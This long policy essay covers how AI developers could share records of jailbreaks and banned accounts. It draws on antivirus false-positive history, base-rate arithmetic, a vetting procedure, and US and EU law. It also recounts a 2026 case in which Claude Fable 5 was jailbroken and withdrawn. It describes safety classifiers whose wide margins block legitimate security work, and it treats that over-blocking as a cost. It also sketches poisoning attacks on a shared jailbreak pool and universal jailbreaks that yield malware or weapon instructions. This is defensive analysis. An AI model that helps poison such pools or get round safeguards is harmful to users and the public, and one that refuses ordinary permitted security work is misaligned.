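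Sixteen of the engines fell into five groups whose verdicts changed together. The largest group contained six differently branded engines, and a typical pair of them had nearly identical verdict histories on 98% of the files. Some groups had a simple explanation. ZoneAlarm used Kaspersky's engine, for example, and Avast and AVG had merged. Using another company's engine is common in the industry. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* mentions that many of the products in that test did so.

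Zhu and colleagues also looked for engines that followed others. They counted a possible case of influence whenever one engine changed its verdict on a file within a week of another making the same change. Four engines (AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure) often followed the rest, but no engine led all the others. A later paper, *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022), cites the study as showing that label copying is widespread. Zhu and colleagues were more cautious, noting that two engines might both react to the same outside blacklist, one more slowly than the other.

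Engines can also make the same mistake independently. The researchers made 80 harmless files by obfuscating two ordinary programs (scrambling their code to make it hard to read). Malware authors do this to hide, but legitimate companies also do it to protect their software from copying. About three-quarters of the engines flagged at least one of these files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The engines made almost no mistakes on 156 harmless programs that weren't obfuscated.

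When the researchers mixed the scrambled harmless files with 120 pieces of ransomware, no threshold worked well. Requiring 45 to 55 engines to agree meant at least 95% of the flagged files were malicious, but it caught only about half of the ransomware. The rule of thumb that eight detections make a file very likely malicious would have failed badly here. The test was small, and all the ransomware came from four original programs, so the exact numbers may not apply to other malware. But the test shows that dozens of engines can agree because they all use the same shortcut.

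### Faulty updates at McAfee and CrowdStrike

A mistake does the most damage when a company sends it to every customer at once. On 21 April 2010, McAfee released a signature update that flagged svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as a virus. The affected computers ran one version of Windows XP, according to US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010). When McAfee's software tried to remove the file, computers restarted over and over or lost their network connection. Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Apologizes for Win XP Antivirus Meltdown* reports that this affected tens of thousands of business computers.

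Almost any test on an ordinary machine with that version of Windows should have revealed the problem. McAfee blamed a recent change to its testing environment. According to 404 Tech Support (2010), which drew on a presentation by McAfee's chief executive and an engineer, an experienced employee had altered the environment to match the computers of a government defence customer, and nobody had changed it back before the release.

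McAfee quickly published a fix, but many customers couldn't install it easily. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains that the tool businesses used to send updates across their networks had helped spread the faulty file. The same tool couldn't repair the affected machines because they were no longer on the network. McAfee later offered to pay reasonable repair costs, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*.

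CrowdStrike's failure on 19 July 2024 was much larger. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems got stuck restarting. The cause was a software crash rather than a false positive. CrowdStrike had sent out new detection rules that expected 21 inputs, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the program looked for the missing input, it crashed and made Windows crash too. A logic error in CrowdStrike's tool for checking new rules had let these through. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of machines were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

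The two mistakes called for different tests. McAfee could have found its mistake by scanning a collection of clean Windows files. CrowdStrike needed to load its new rules on a real machine, because its update could have passed a scan of clean files and still crashed customers' computers. Both companies could have limited the damage by sending their updates to a few customers first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines and waited to see what happened, it would have crashed about 80,000 computers instead of 8 million.

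### What antivirus companies changed

CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after the outage. Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* (2024) also lists wider testing, a fix to the faulty checking tool, and an option for customers to control when they receive new rules. The company hired two outside firms to review its code and release process.

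After the 2013 attack, Microsoft changed how it handled incoming files. Batchelder and Jia list a requirement that companies sharing samples attest to where they got them. Microsoft's automated systems also stopped giving a file "credit" for having been flagged by another company. Together, these changes make it much harder for a file to look dangerous just because many companies have shared it.

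VirusTotal (2015) started to collect known clean files by asking large software companies to share their catalogues, so that it could alert an antivirus company whenever that company's engine flagged one of the files. In the first week, with only Microsoft's catalogue, this led to corrections of more than 6,000 false positives. VirusTotal also tagged the clean files before passing them on, so that recipients would know to ignore any mistaken verdicts.

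No collection of harmless files can be complete, and Sharov acknowledged that Dr.Web still had false positives for this reason. He argued that a company also needs its own staff and systems to analyse what it receives. He called these a second product that customers never see, and complained that some very successful competitors had hardly invested in it.

These measures seem to have helped. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies no longer accepted a competitor's verdict without question. AVG's former chief technology officer said the company had received several waves of bad samples a year for about four years, and that they stopped in early 2013 after it installed special filters. This evidence is weak, since the executives had products to sell and the attacks may have stopped for other reasons.

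### Poisoned and mislabelled records of AI misuse

Someone could attack an exchange of jailbreaks much as the 2013 attacker misled Microsoft. Suppose a company sells a tax assistant that runs on a member's model and sends the same paragraph of instructions with every request. An attacker could add that paragraph to a few hundred jailbreaks and try them on a member's model. The member would notice and share the jailbreaks. Other members would train classifiers on them, and a classifier could easily learn to block the paragraph, since it appears in every example. It would then block requests from the tax assistant's real customers.

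An attacker could also try to add harmful prompts to the pool labeled as harmless, which would train classifiers to let similar prompts through. This would be harder to notice because no one would complain when those prompts got through.

Honest mistakes will probably be more common than either attack, and many will come from caution. For example, the safety classifiers for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 have what Anthropic calls a "safety margin" for cybersecurity, which means they block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including some legitimate work. Anthropic made this margin larger than for previous models to catch more dangerous requests, and accepted more false positives as a result.

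The margin affects a lot of ordinary security work. Anthropic isn't very worried about people scanning publicly accessible systems or looking for flaws that other tools can already find, but its classifiers still block a large fraction of these requests. They also block penetration testing, where a company pays someone to try to break into its systems, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate. The classifiers are supposed to allow people to analyse logs and take malware apart, but Anthropic expects them to sometimes block this work too.

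A classifier with a wide safety margin may block a request only because it couldn't rule out harm. That may be sensible for one model, but it creates bad labels for a shared pool. If the sender shares all its blocked requests as examples of abuse, a recipient that trains on them will treat everything in the sender's margin as harmful and then add a margin of its own. If the sender later trains on the recipient's blocked requests, both classifiers will become stricter although nobody has found new abuse. Security staff, who fix the flaws that attackers use, would be the first to notice the stricter blocking. Each record should therefore state whether a person confirmed the abuse or a classifier blocked the request as a precaution.

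The same kind of error can spread from one developer to another. Suppose a developer bans a security tester by mistake and shares a coded version of the tester's payment card number. A second developer matches it to one of its own accounts and bans the tester too. A third sees two bans, treats the case as confirmed, and adds its own. When the tester appeals to the first developer, its staff see that two other companies seem to have reached the same conclusion. The tester has lost access to three services because of one mistake, and may not know which company made it.

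### What small error rates do to 100 million requests

Because harmful requests are rare, even a detector with a low error rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will then raise 950 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

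Now suppose the developer adds a carelessly written rule from the pool. The rule catches 10 of the 50 harmful requests that the detector missed, but it also flags another 0.05% of harmless requests. That adds 50,000 false alarms, or 5,000 for each additional harmful request it catches. At two minutes each, staff would need almost 1,700 hours to check them. If five developers of the same size adopted the rule, they would wrongly flag 250,000 requests in total.

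| What the developer uses | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own detector | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.94% |
| Its detector and a careless shared rule | 960 | about 150,000 | 0.64% |
| Its detector and a carefully tested rule | 960 | about 106,000 | 0.90% |

The last row uses the error rate of the rule in the invented invoice fraud case, which matched 3 of 50,000 harmless prompts. Even at that low rate, the rule would wrongly flag 6,000 of the 100 million requests.

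Even a rule that matches none of 50,000 randomly chosen harmless prompts could still plausibly cause up to 6,000 false alarms. By a standard approximation, when a rule matches none of *n* such prompts, the upper limit on its true error rate is 3/*n* at 95% confidence. To be fairly confident of fewer than 100 false alarms, the developer would need to test the rule on about 3 million harmless prompts and find no matches. The easiest way to get that many is to run the rule on live traffic without letting it block anything.

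A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the detector's true alarms and 1% of its false ones, that leaves 855 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, which a small team could review. But the second check has to make different mistakes from the detector. If the developer trained both on the same shared records, the second check might keep most of the detector's false alarms, much as engines on VirusTotal gave the same verdicts on obfuscated files.

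The calculation also shows why a single alarm shouldn't lead to a ban. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and independent errors, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm. In practice, false alarms would fall mostly on people whose work resembles an attack, so some of them would set off alarms every week while most users never would. A developer can reasonably block one answer because of an alarm, but it needs much better evidence to close an account or send someone's details to its rivals.

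### A procedure for checking shared records

A member of an exchange could handle each incoming record in the following order.

1. Record its provenance, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. The entry should name the member that first observed the activity, the date, how that member found it, and whether a person reviewed it. Anyone who confirms the record later should add how they checked it. Confirmations that only repeat the first report should count for nothing.

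2. Look for signs of poisoning. Staff or software should compare the record with known harmless material, such as the standard instructions that popular apps send, and remove anything that matches. A sudden batch of near-identical jailbreaks from an unfamiliar source deserves a closer look before anyone trains on it.

3. Test the claim independently. The member should try the jailbreak several times on its own model, and the exchange's outside body should repeat it on the sender's model if the sender still has that version. For an account record, staff should look for misuse on their own service and not rely on the other developer's ban.

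4. Test the rule or classifier on harmless requests. Ordinary prompts aren't enough, since the engines in Zhu and colleagues' study did very well on ordinary programs and badly on obfuscated ones. The collection should include plenty of legitimate requests that look suspicious, such as security testing, malware analysis and questions about fraud prevention. Members can run the test on their own customers' requests and share only the error rate, which avoids exposing private conversations.

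5. Run the rule silently on live traffic. It should log its matches without blocking anything, while staff review a random sample of them. The member should decide beforehand how many false alarms it will accept, because it will be tempting to excuse a bad result once everyone wants the rule released.

6. Release it in stages, for example to 1% of traffic, then 10%, then all of it. Software should stop the rollout automatically if the number of blocked requests jumps or the service starts to fail.

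7. Keep a quick way to withdraw it. Staff should be able to switch off each rule separately and return to the previous version of a classifier. If the sender retracts a record, the exchange should notify every member that received it, and each should confirm that it has removed the record from its rules and training data. Removing it from the training data doesn't change a classifier that has already learned from it, so the member may also have to retrain.

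8. Give users an appeal. The developer should tell a banned user that it acted partly on information from another company, unless this would endanger an investigation, and someone who wasn't involved in the ban should review it.

The full procedure could take several days, which is too long for a jailbreak that gives people usable instructions for a weapon. A member could instead block the exact text and close variants immediately, then carry out the checks while the block is in place. A block this narrow is unlikely to affect many innocent users, whereas a hastily retrained classifier could affect thousands. The block should expire after perhaps 48 hours unless someone renews it, because people tend to forget about temporary measures, as happened with McAfee's altered testing environment.

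If the first developer reverses a ban on appeal, it should send the correction to everyone who received the record, and each of them should reopen any ban that relied on it. A reviewer considering an appeal should use the provenance entry to discount bans that all go back to the same report. The reviewer will still have to reject some appeals, because real abusers will also claim to be innocent. AV-Comparatives has a similar problem when antivirus companies dispute the files in its tests. In the test where so many products turned out to use borrowed engines, it received 38 disputes and accepted 25, but it has also caught companies insisting that clearly malicious files were clean. The outside body should count each sender's reversed bans so that members know whose account records need the most checking.

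## Antitrust, liability and privacy law

An AI developer that bans the wrong person because of a rival's record may face a lawsuit, even if it reverses the ban. A regulator or a competitor might also object to the developers sharing records at all. Security companies faced most of these risks first, and US courts, regulators and Congress gave them a good deal of protection. AI developers can probably rely on much of that protection when they share records of hacking. The protection is much weaker for records about biological weapons or ordinary fraud, and it doesn't override European privacy law.

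### Why agreements between rivals draw scrutiny

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Rivals that exchange information can violate the Act if the exchange helps them coordinate, for example by revealing their future prices. A private plaintiff that wins can collect three times its damages, so company lawyers tend to be cautious even when the risk is small.

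In April 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint statement to reassure companies that wanted to share cyber threat information. The agencies said they would apply the rule of reason, and that such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes their conclusion that antitrust shouldn't be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The Justice Department had already cleared a similar exchange in the electricity industry in 2000.

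The same reasoning applies to most jailbreaks, which reveal little about a developer's prices or release plans. It applies less well to capability warnings, which can reveal something about a developer's next product. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers both, so members should probably have a lawyer review each capability warning but let researchers send jailbreaks without asking each time.

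Researchers often can't do that currently. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers at AI companies don't think the law is clear enough to let researchers contact their counterparts directly. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. They can still review a specific plan in advance, but a review often takes months. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and hadn't discussed how to counter it.

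The article comes from an institute that advised the sponsors of a bill to change the law, so the institute has a stake in the question. The article also concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests. Forum members have exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks under current law, which supports Miller's view. The best-known antitrust lawsuit involving antivirus companies, which the testing firm NSS Labs filed in 2018, was about product tests, not sample sharing. But even if the risk of enforcement is low, the perception that enforcers might act can deter a cautious company, as Lawfare points out.

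### What the 2015 Act covers

The 2014 statement described how two federal agencies would enforce the law, but it couldn't stop a state or a private company from suing. Congress provided firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. The Act also blocks lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules and lets companies share indicators despite other US laws, including privacy laws. It doesn't permit boycotts or the exchange of prices, customer lists or competitive plans.

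As of early December 2026, the Act is in force but will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Its original term ended in September 2025, and it has since gone through several short renewals and lapses. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version wouldn't (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). On 8 December, House lawmakers introduced a stopgap spending bill that includes another extension (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

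If the Act lapses again, it will still protect sharing that took place beforehand, so members of an exchange should log the date of every record they send. They should also agree in advance on what they will stop sending during a lapse. AI developers would be starting a new exchange, and Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call that the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from doing that, although existing exchanges hadn't changed much.

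Under the Act, cyber threat indicators include information needed to describe or identify a method of defeating a security control, a security vulnerability, or another attribute of a cybersecurity threat. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. Congress excluded actions that only violate a consumer terms-of-service agreement.

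A jailbreak that gets a model to write malware probably meets this definition. The attacker uses one system, the model, to prepare an attack on another, and the threatened system doesn't have to belong to the developer that shares the record. A lawyer could object that a model's safeguards aren't a "security control", because the Act defines such controls as protecting a system and its information, while the safeguards mostly protect other people. The jailbreak might still meet the definition as another attribute of the threat.

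A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen probably doesn't meet the definition, because it threatens people, not computers. A developer could argue that the jailbreak harms the "integrity" of its model, but the model keeps working, the attacker steals nothing, and under the Act, someone using an ordinary chat account may have done little more than break the terms of service. So developers could probably share a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of harmful request, to prevent cyberattacks, but the Act might not protect them if they shared the same text to prevent biological attacks.

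Whether the Act covers a banned account's details depends on what the user did. The hypothetical invoice fraudster attached malware to the fake invoices, so the payment card and network addresses could help identify a cybersecurity threat. If the fraudster had sent the invoices without malware, the scheme would have deceived people without attacking a computer, and the Act probably wouldn't apply. Even in clear hacking cases, a developer that shared details of thousands of accounts at once, with little evidence about each, would risk someone calling the data a customer list.

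Just Security concludes that the Act doesn't cover current AI risks. Daniel thinks there is a good argument that it covers much of what AI companies need, but he wants Congress to add terms for threats such as distillation. Both seem partly right, since the Act appears to cover hacking but not biological weapons.

### A bill for AI developers

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced a bill to fill some of these gaps. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would let companies exchange information about a list of serious AI risks without violating antitrust law. The list includes help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons; major disruption of critical infrastructure; loss of control over an AI system; and theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that threatens national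 security.

| Shared record | 2015 Act | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that yields malware | Probably covered | Covered if it substantially helps with a cyber weapon or another listed risk |
| Jailbreak that yields instructions for a biological weapon | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Account banned for spreading malware | Probably covered, without unrelated personal data | Covered if the malware poses a listed risk |
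| Account banned for fake invoices alone | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The bill offers much less than the 2015 Act in other respects. It covers only antitrust law, so a developer would not be protected from claims of defamation, negligence or breach of privacy. If someone sued, the developer would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose, with at most an "insubstantial part" of its action serving any other purpose. That could be difficult in a distillation case, because developers also lose customers when their models are copied. Recipients would need internal controls to stop the information being used for other purposes, such as product planning.

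Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model's release if they notified the Justice Department first. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) mentions notice before "any coordinated action", but the bill's text requires notice only for agreements to delay or limit AI, so a developer wouldn't have to notify anyone before sharing a jailbreak with a competitor.

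Most of the opposition to an exemption concerns these delays. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking for a broad exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors debate whether companies that coordinate the rollout of new capabilities need special protection. Rivals that agree to release products later might well raise prices or keep out newcomers, but it's hard to see how they could do either by exchanging jailbreaks.

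Congress could therefore pass the sharing provisions without the rest. In a statement released by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI says that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". That gives sceptics a good reason to support a narrow exemption. Sharing will increase if antitrust law is the obstacle, and if sharing doesn't increase, the companies will have to give another explanation. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but no such exemption appears to have become law.

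The Justice Department and the FTC could help sooner by issuing an AI version of their 2014 statement. They hadn't done so by August 2026, according to Just Security. A new statement wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, but it would give in-house lawyers something to cite when a researcher asks permission to warn a rival.

Several proposals would instead create organisations for sharing information. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an AI information sharing and analysis centre, modelled on those in industries such as banking. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that a year later the government announced a group to bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information on software vulnerabilities. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat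 fusion centre. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) reports that by October the task force was having trouble with expertise and partnerships, and that the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency had no visible part in the work. None of these bodies would by itself exempt members from antitrust law, so members would still depend on the 2015 Act or a new law.

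### When a blocked company sues

Antivirus companies also needed protection from lawsuits by the makers of software they blocked. In the US, this came from Section 230, a 1996 law best known for protecting websites from lawsuits over their users' posts. The law also protects companies that supply tools for blocking material they or their users consider "objectionable".

Zango, a company that gave people free videos and games if they agreed to see advertisements, sued Kaspersky for interfering with its business after Kaspersky's software blocked its programs as adware. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 protected Kaspersky. Zango hadn't properly argued that its software wasn't "objectionable", so the court didn't decide what that word covers. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that a company might abuse this immunity to block competitors.

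Enigma Software later accused a competitor, the antivirus company Malwarebytes, of doing that. In 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria for unwanted programs and began to flag Enigma's programs. Enigma said the real purpose was to take its customers, which Malwarebytes denied. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 doesn't protect a company that blocks a competitor's software for anticompetitive reasons. In 2023 it ruled that a security company makes factual claims when it calls a competitor's software "malicious" and a "threat", and that the competitor can try to prove those claims false under false advertising law.

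Both rulings came before any trial and assumed that Enigma's account was true, so neither established that Malwarebytes had acted unfairly. But a case like this can keep a company in court for years even if the company never loses. In 2020, a district court dismissed a case against Malwarebytes by Asurvio, which sold software for updating device drivers, partly because the two companies weren't direct competitors. A security company is therefore fairly safe legally when it blocks a program, unless the program belongs to a rival that can plausibly allege that the real motive was commercial.

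### Banning a user on a rival's word

Like Kaspersky's product, a detection rule that one AI developer gives another is a tool for blocking harmful material. Sharing a record that accuses a particular person is riskier. If a developer wrongly tells its rivals that an account holder is a criminal, the account holder could sue for defamation, and Section 230 doesn't protect a company's own statements. Many US states give some protection to honest statements between parties with a common interest, but a company can lose that protection by being reckless.

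The sender can lower this risk by describing what it saw and leaving out its conclusions. "This card paid for an account that sent 40 requests for password-stealing code on 3 November" is easier to defend than "this card belongs to a hacker". The description is also more useful to a recipient that has to decide whether the behaviour would break its own rules.

A developer's contract usually allows it to close accounts, so in the US an ordinary customer would often struggle to win a case over a ban alone. A business would have a better chance, especially if it competes with the developer. Suppose a start-up uses three developers' models while training its own, and all three ban it for distillation within a day of exchanging records. The start-up could argue that they conspired to keep it out of the market. The 2015 Act doesn't permit boycotts, and the July 2026 bill's protection for sharing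 doesn't cover them.

Members should therefore exchange evidence but decide separately what to do about it. Each should look for misuse on its own service, apply its own rules and write down its reasons before it learns what the others decided. They shouldn't discuss banning competitors at the exchange's meetings. Someone outside the sales and product teams should make the decision, because an email about winning the start-up's customers would be very damaging in court.

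An outside body that keeps records on individuals may have its own legal duties. US banks share reports of misused accounts through ChexSystems, which operates under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and lets people see their files and dispute mistakes. It's unclear whether a court would apply that law to an AI exchange, but an exchange that already let people see and correct their records would face much less legal risk if a court did.

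### When a jailbreak report becomes evidence

Knowing about a danger can also expose a developer to liability. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff generally must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Suppose a developer receives a jailbreak from a rival in March and doesn't fix it, and in June someone uses it to help carry out an attack. The victims' lawyers could demand the developer's records, find the March report and argue that the company had known about the danger for three months.

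Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, suggest that fear of liability may lead companies to ignore reports. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that recording a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. An understaffed safety team could equally explain the lack of a fuller response. A pool would increase the fear of liability, because one report would create a record at every member company.

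Antivirus companies had less reason to worry about liability, because their licences usually limited what customers could recover for a missed virus, and the people harmed were mostly customers. Someone injured in an attack planned with an AI model may never have agreed to the developer's terms. The 2015 Act also states that it creates no duty to warn anyone or to act after receiving an indicator, but a plaintiff could still argue that such a duty exists under other law. A draft House bill from October 2026 would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

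A developer that refuses to look at reports can still be held liable, though, because courts can ask what a reasonable company would have known. Deliberately avoiding reports would also make a poor impression on a jury. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court held the tugs' owner responsible even though most tugs didn't carry radios. Once a good exchange exists, a plaintiff could similarly argue that a developer should have joined it, even if most developers hadn't. A member that receives a report, tests it the same day and records the fix has much better evidence of reasonable care than a company with no records.

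The Frontier Model Forum wants lawmakers to reduce the legal risk for companies that share information. It argues that taking part in an exchange shouldn't oblige companies to report to regulators, because they would then limit what they share. It also warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties or lawsuits.

This argument is reasonable, but broad legal protection would shield companies from accountability. SB 3444, a state bill, would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI testified for it in April 2026 and later backed away. Anthropic opposed it, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount. The forum is asking for much narrower protection, but a company could abuse that too. If the law kept everything sent to an exchange out of court, a developer could send its most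 embarrassing reports there and then refuse to hand them over in a lawsuit.

Under a 2005 US law, hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to patient safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally can't use those analyses in court, though they can still use the patient's original medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's message to the exchange and any discussion of it there, while leaving the original jailbreak report, the model's logs and the date of the fix available to a court.

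Current reporting laws probably interfere with sharing less than the forum fears. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require it within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties mostly concern actual harm or a serious loss of control, so a developer that receives a working jailbreak usually has nothing to report. If the record shows that the developer's own model helped to injure someone, it may have to report that, and it shouldn't be excused because it learned of the injury from a rival.

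### Privacy law in the EU and the US

Conversations and account details, unlike most malware samples, are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A developer needs a legal basis to share them, most likely "legitimate interests". To rely on it, the developer must have a real need that nothing less intrusive would meet, and must check that the person's own interests don't outweigh that need. The GDPR's preamble lists network security and fraud prevention as possible legitimate interests, which helps security companies and would help AI developers in similar cases.

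A developer could probably justify sharing the card number linked to a malware campaign more easily than the user's whole conversation. If a detection rule would protect the recipient equally well, sharing the conversation isn't necessary. Conversations often reveal users' health, religion or politics, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Sharing records that accuse someone of a crime is also difficult, because many companies can process data about criminal offences only where national law allows it. In the Netherlands, companies may need a permit from the privacy regulator before they share a blacklist of suspected offenders.

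People also have a right, with exceptions, to know that a company obtained their data from someone else. A developer can delay telling a suspect if telling them would seriously harm an investigation, but it can't keep every record secret forever. A sender that corrects or deletes a record generally has to tell everyone who received it. An exchange that sends retractions to stop mistaken bans from spreading would meet most of this requirement.

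The US has no general federal privacy law, but the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars many online services from revealing the contents of customers' messages. It does let them give other companies account details such as names and addresses. Courts haven't settled how far the Act covers conversations with AI models. If it does cover them, a developer could give a rival a banned user's email address but might not be able to share the conversations that led to the ban.

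The 2015 Act helps when the conversation contains a cyber threat indicator. A company can share the indicator despite other US laws, but it must first remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. In a phishing email, for example, the sender's address is directly related to the threat but the recipients' names usually aren't, according to government guidance from 2016.

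California's privacy law could create a problem for exchanges with a points system. It defines a "sale" of personal data as giving the data to a third party for money or "other valuable consideration". If a member earns access to other companies' account records by contributing its own, a court might consider this a sale. Californians can opt out of the sale of their data, and abusers would have good reason to do so. The exchange could avoid the problem by awarding points only for jailbreaks, rules and test results, which don't have to contain personal data.

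### What remains after removing personal data

Removing names makes shared data only slightly less useful for testing a jailbreak, but much less useful for finding the same person. According to Just Security, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies combat distillation by sharing account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Of these, only hashed prompts and some patterns of behaviour are likely to stay useful without any link to an account.

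| Change before sharing | What a recipient can still do | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Replace names and contact details in a conversation | Test the jailbreak and train a classifier | Links to victims and accomplices |
| Keep only the jailbreak and delete the rest | Test the jailbreak | Evidence of what the user wanted |
| Shorten the network address | Notice a burst of activity from one area of the internet | A match to a single connection, so more innocent users match |
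| Replace exact times with dates | Study trends | Evidence that two accounts acted in the same minute |
| Replace a card number with a code | Find the same card | Runs of similar numbers from one issuer |

These changes don't always make a record anonymous. A conversation about a bakery, a divorce and a lawsuit in a small town can identify someone even if it contains no names. A developer could have a model rewrite the conversation with invented details, then check that the jailbreak still works on the original model. Staff would still have to read a sample of the rewritten conversations, because the rewriting model might miss an unusual detail. Similarly, a coded card number is useful only to a rival that can match it to a customer, and for that rival it can still be personal data.

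Members could reduce the problem with private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. A dishonest member could still fill its list with guessed card numbers, so the exchange would have to limit the number of entries and audit unusual ones.

An exchange could also share account records in two steps. A developer would first send a coded card number, the type of abuse and the dates. A rival that found a match would check that customer's activity on its own service. If it saw signs of similar abuse, it could ask the sender for specific evidence. The exchange would thus send personal details only to a company with a reason to see them, which is easier to justify under the GDPR. The second step might take a day, so in an emergency the rival could temporarily restrict the account's riskiest uses while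 it waited.

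## Handling reports from outside researchers and informing governments

A university researcher, a hobbyist or a competitor's security team may find a jailbreak before the developer does, and then has to decide whom to tell. In June 2026, one company's report about another's model reached the US government, which responded with an order that took the model offline worldwide. Nobody had agreed beforehand who should check such a report, how to rate it, or how long the developer should have to fix the problem.

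### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but its safety classifiers blocked most hacking requests.

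Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, but also develops its own models. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials shortly afterwards. Amazon didn't confirm that it had tested the model, but said governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

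On the evening of 12 June, the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

The administration and Anthropic gave different accounts of what had happened. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, a senior technology adviser to the president, posted the next day that a trusted partner had reported the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The article also cites an unnamed source who claimed that officials suspected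 a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

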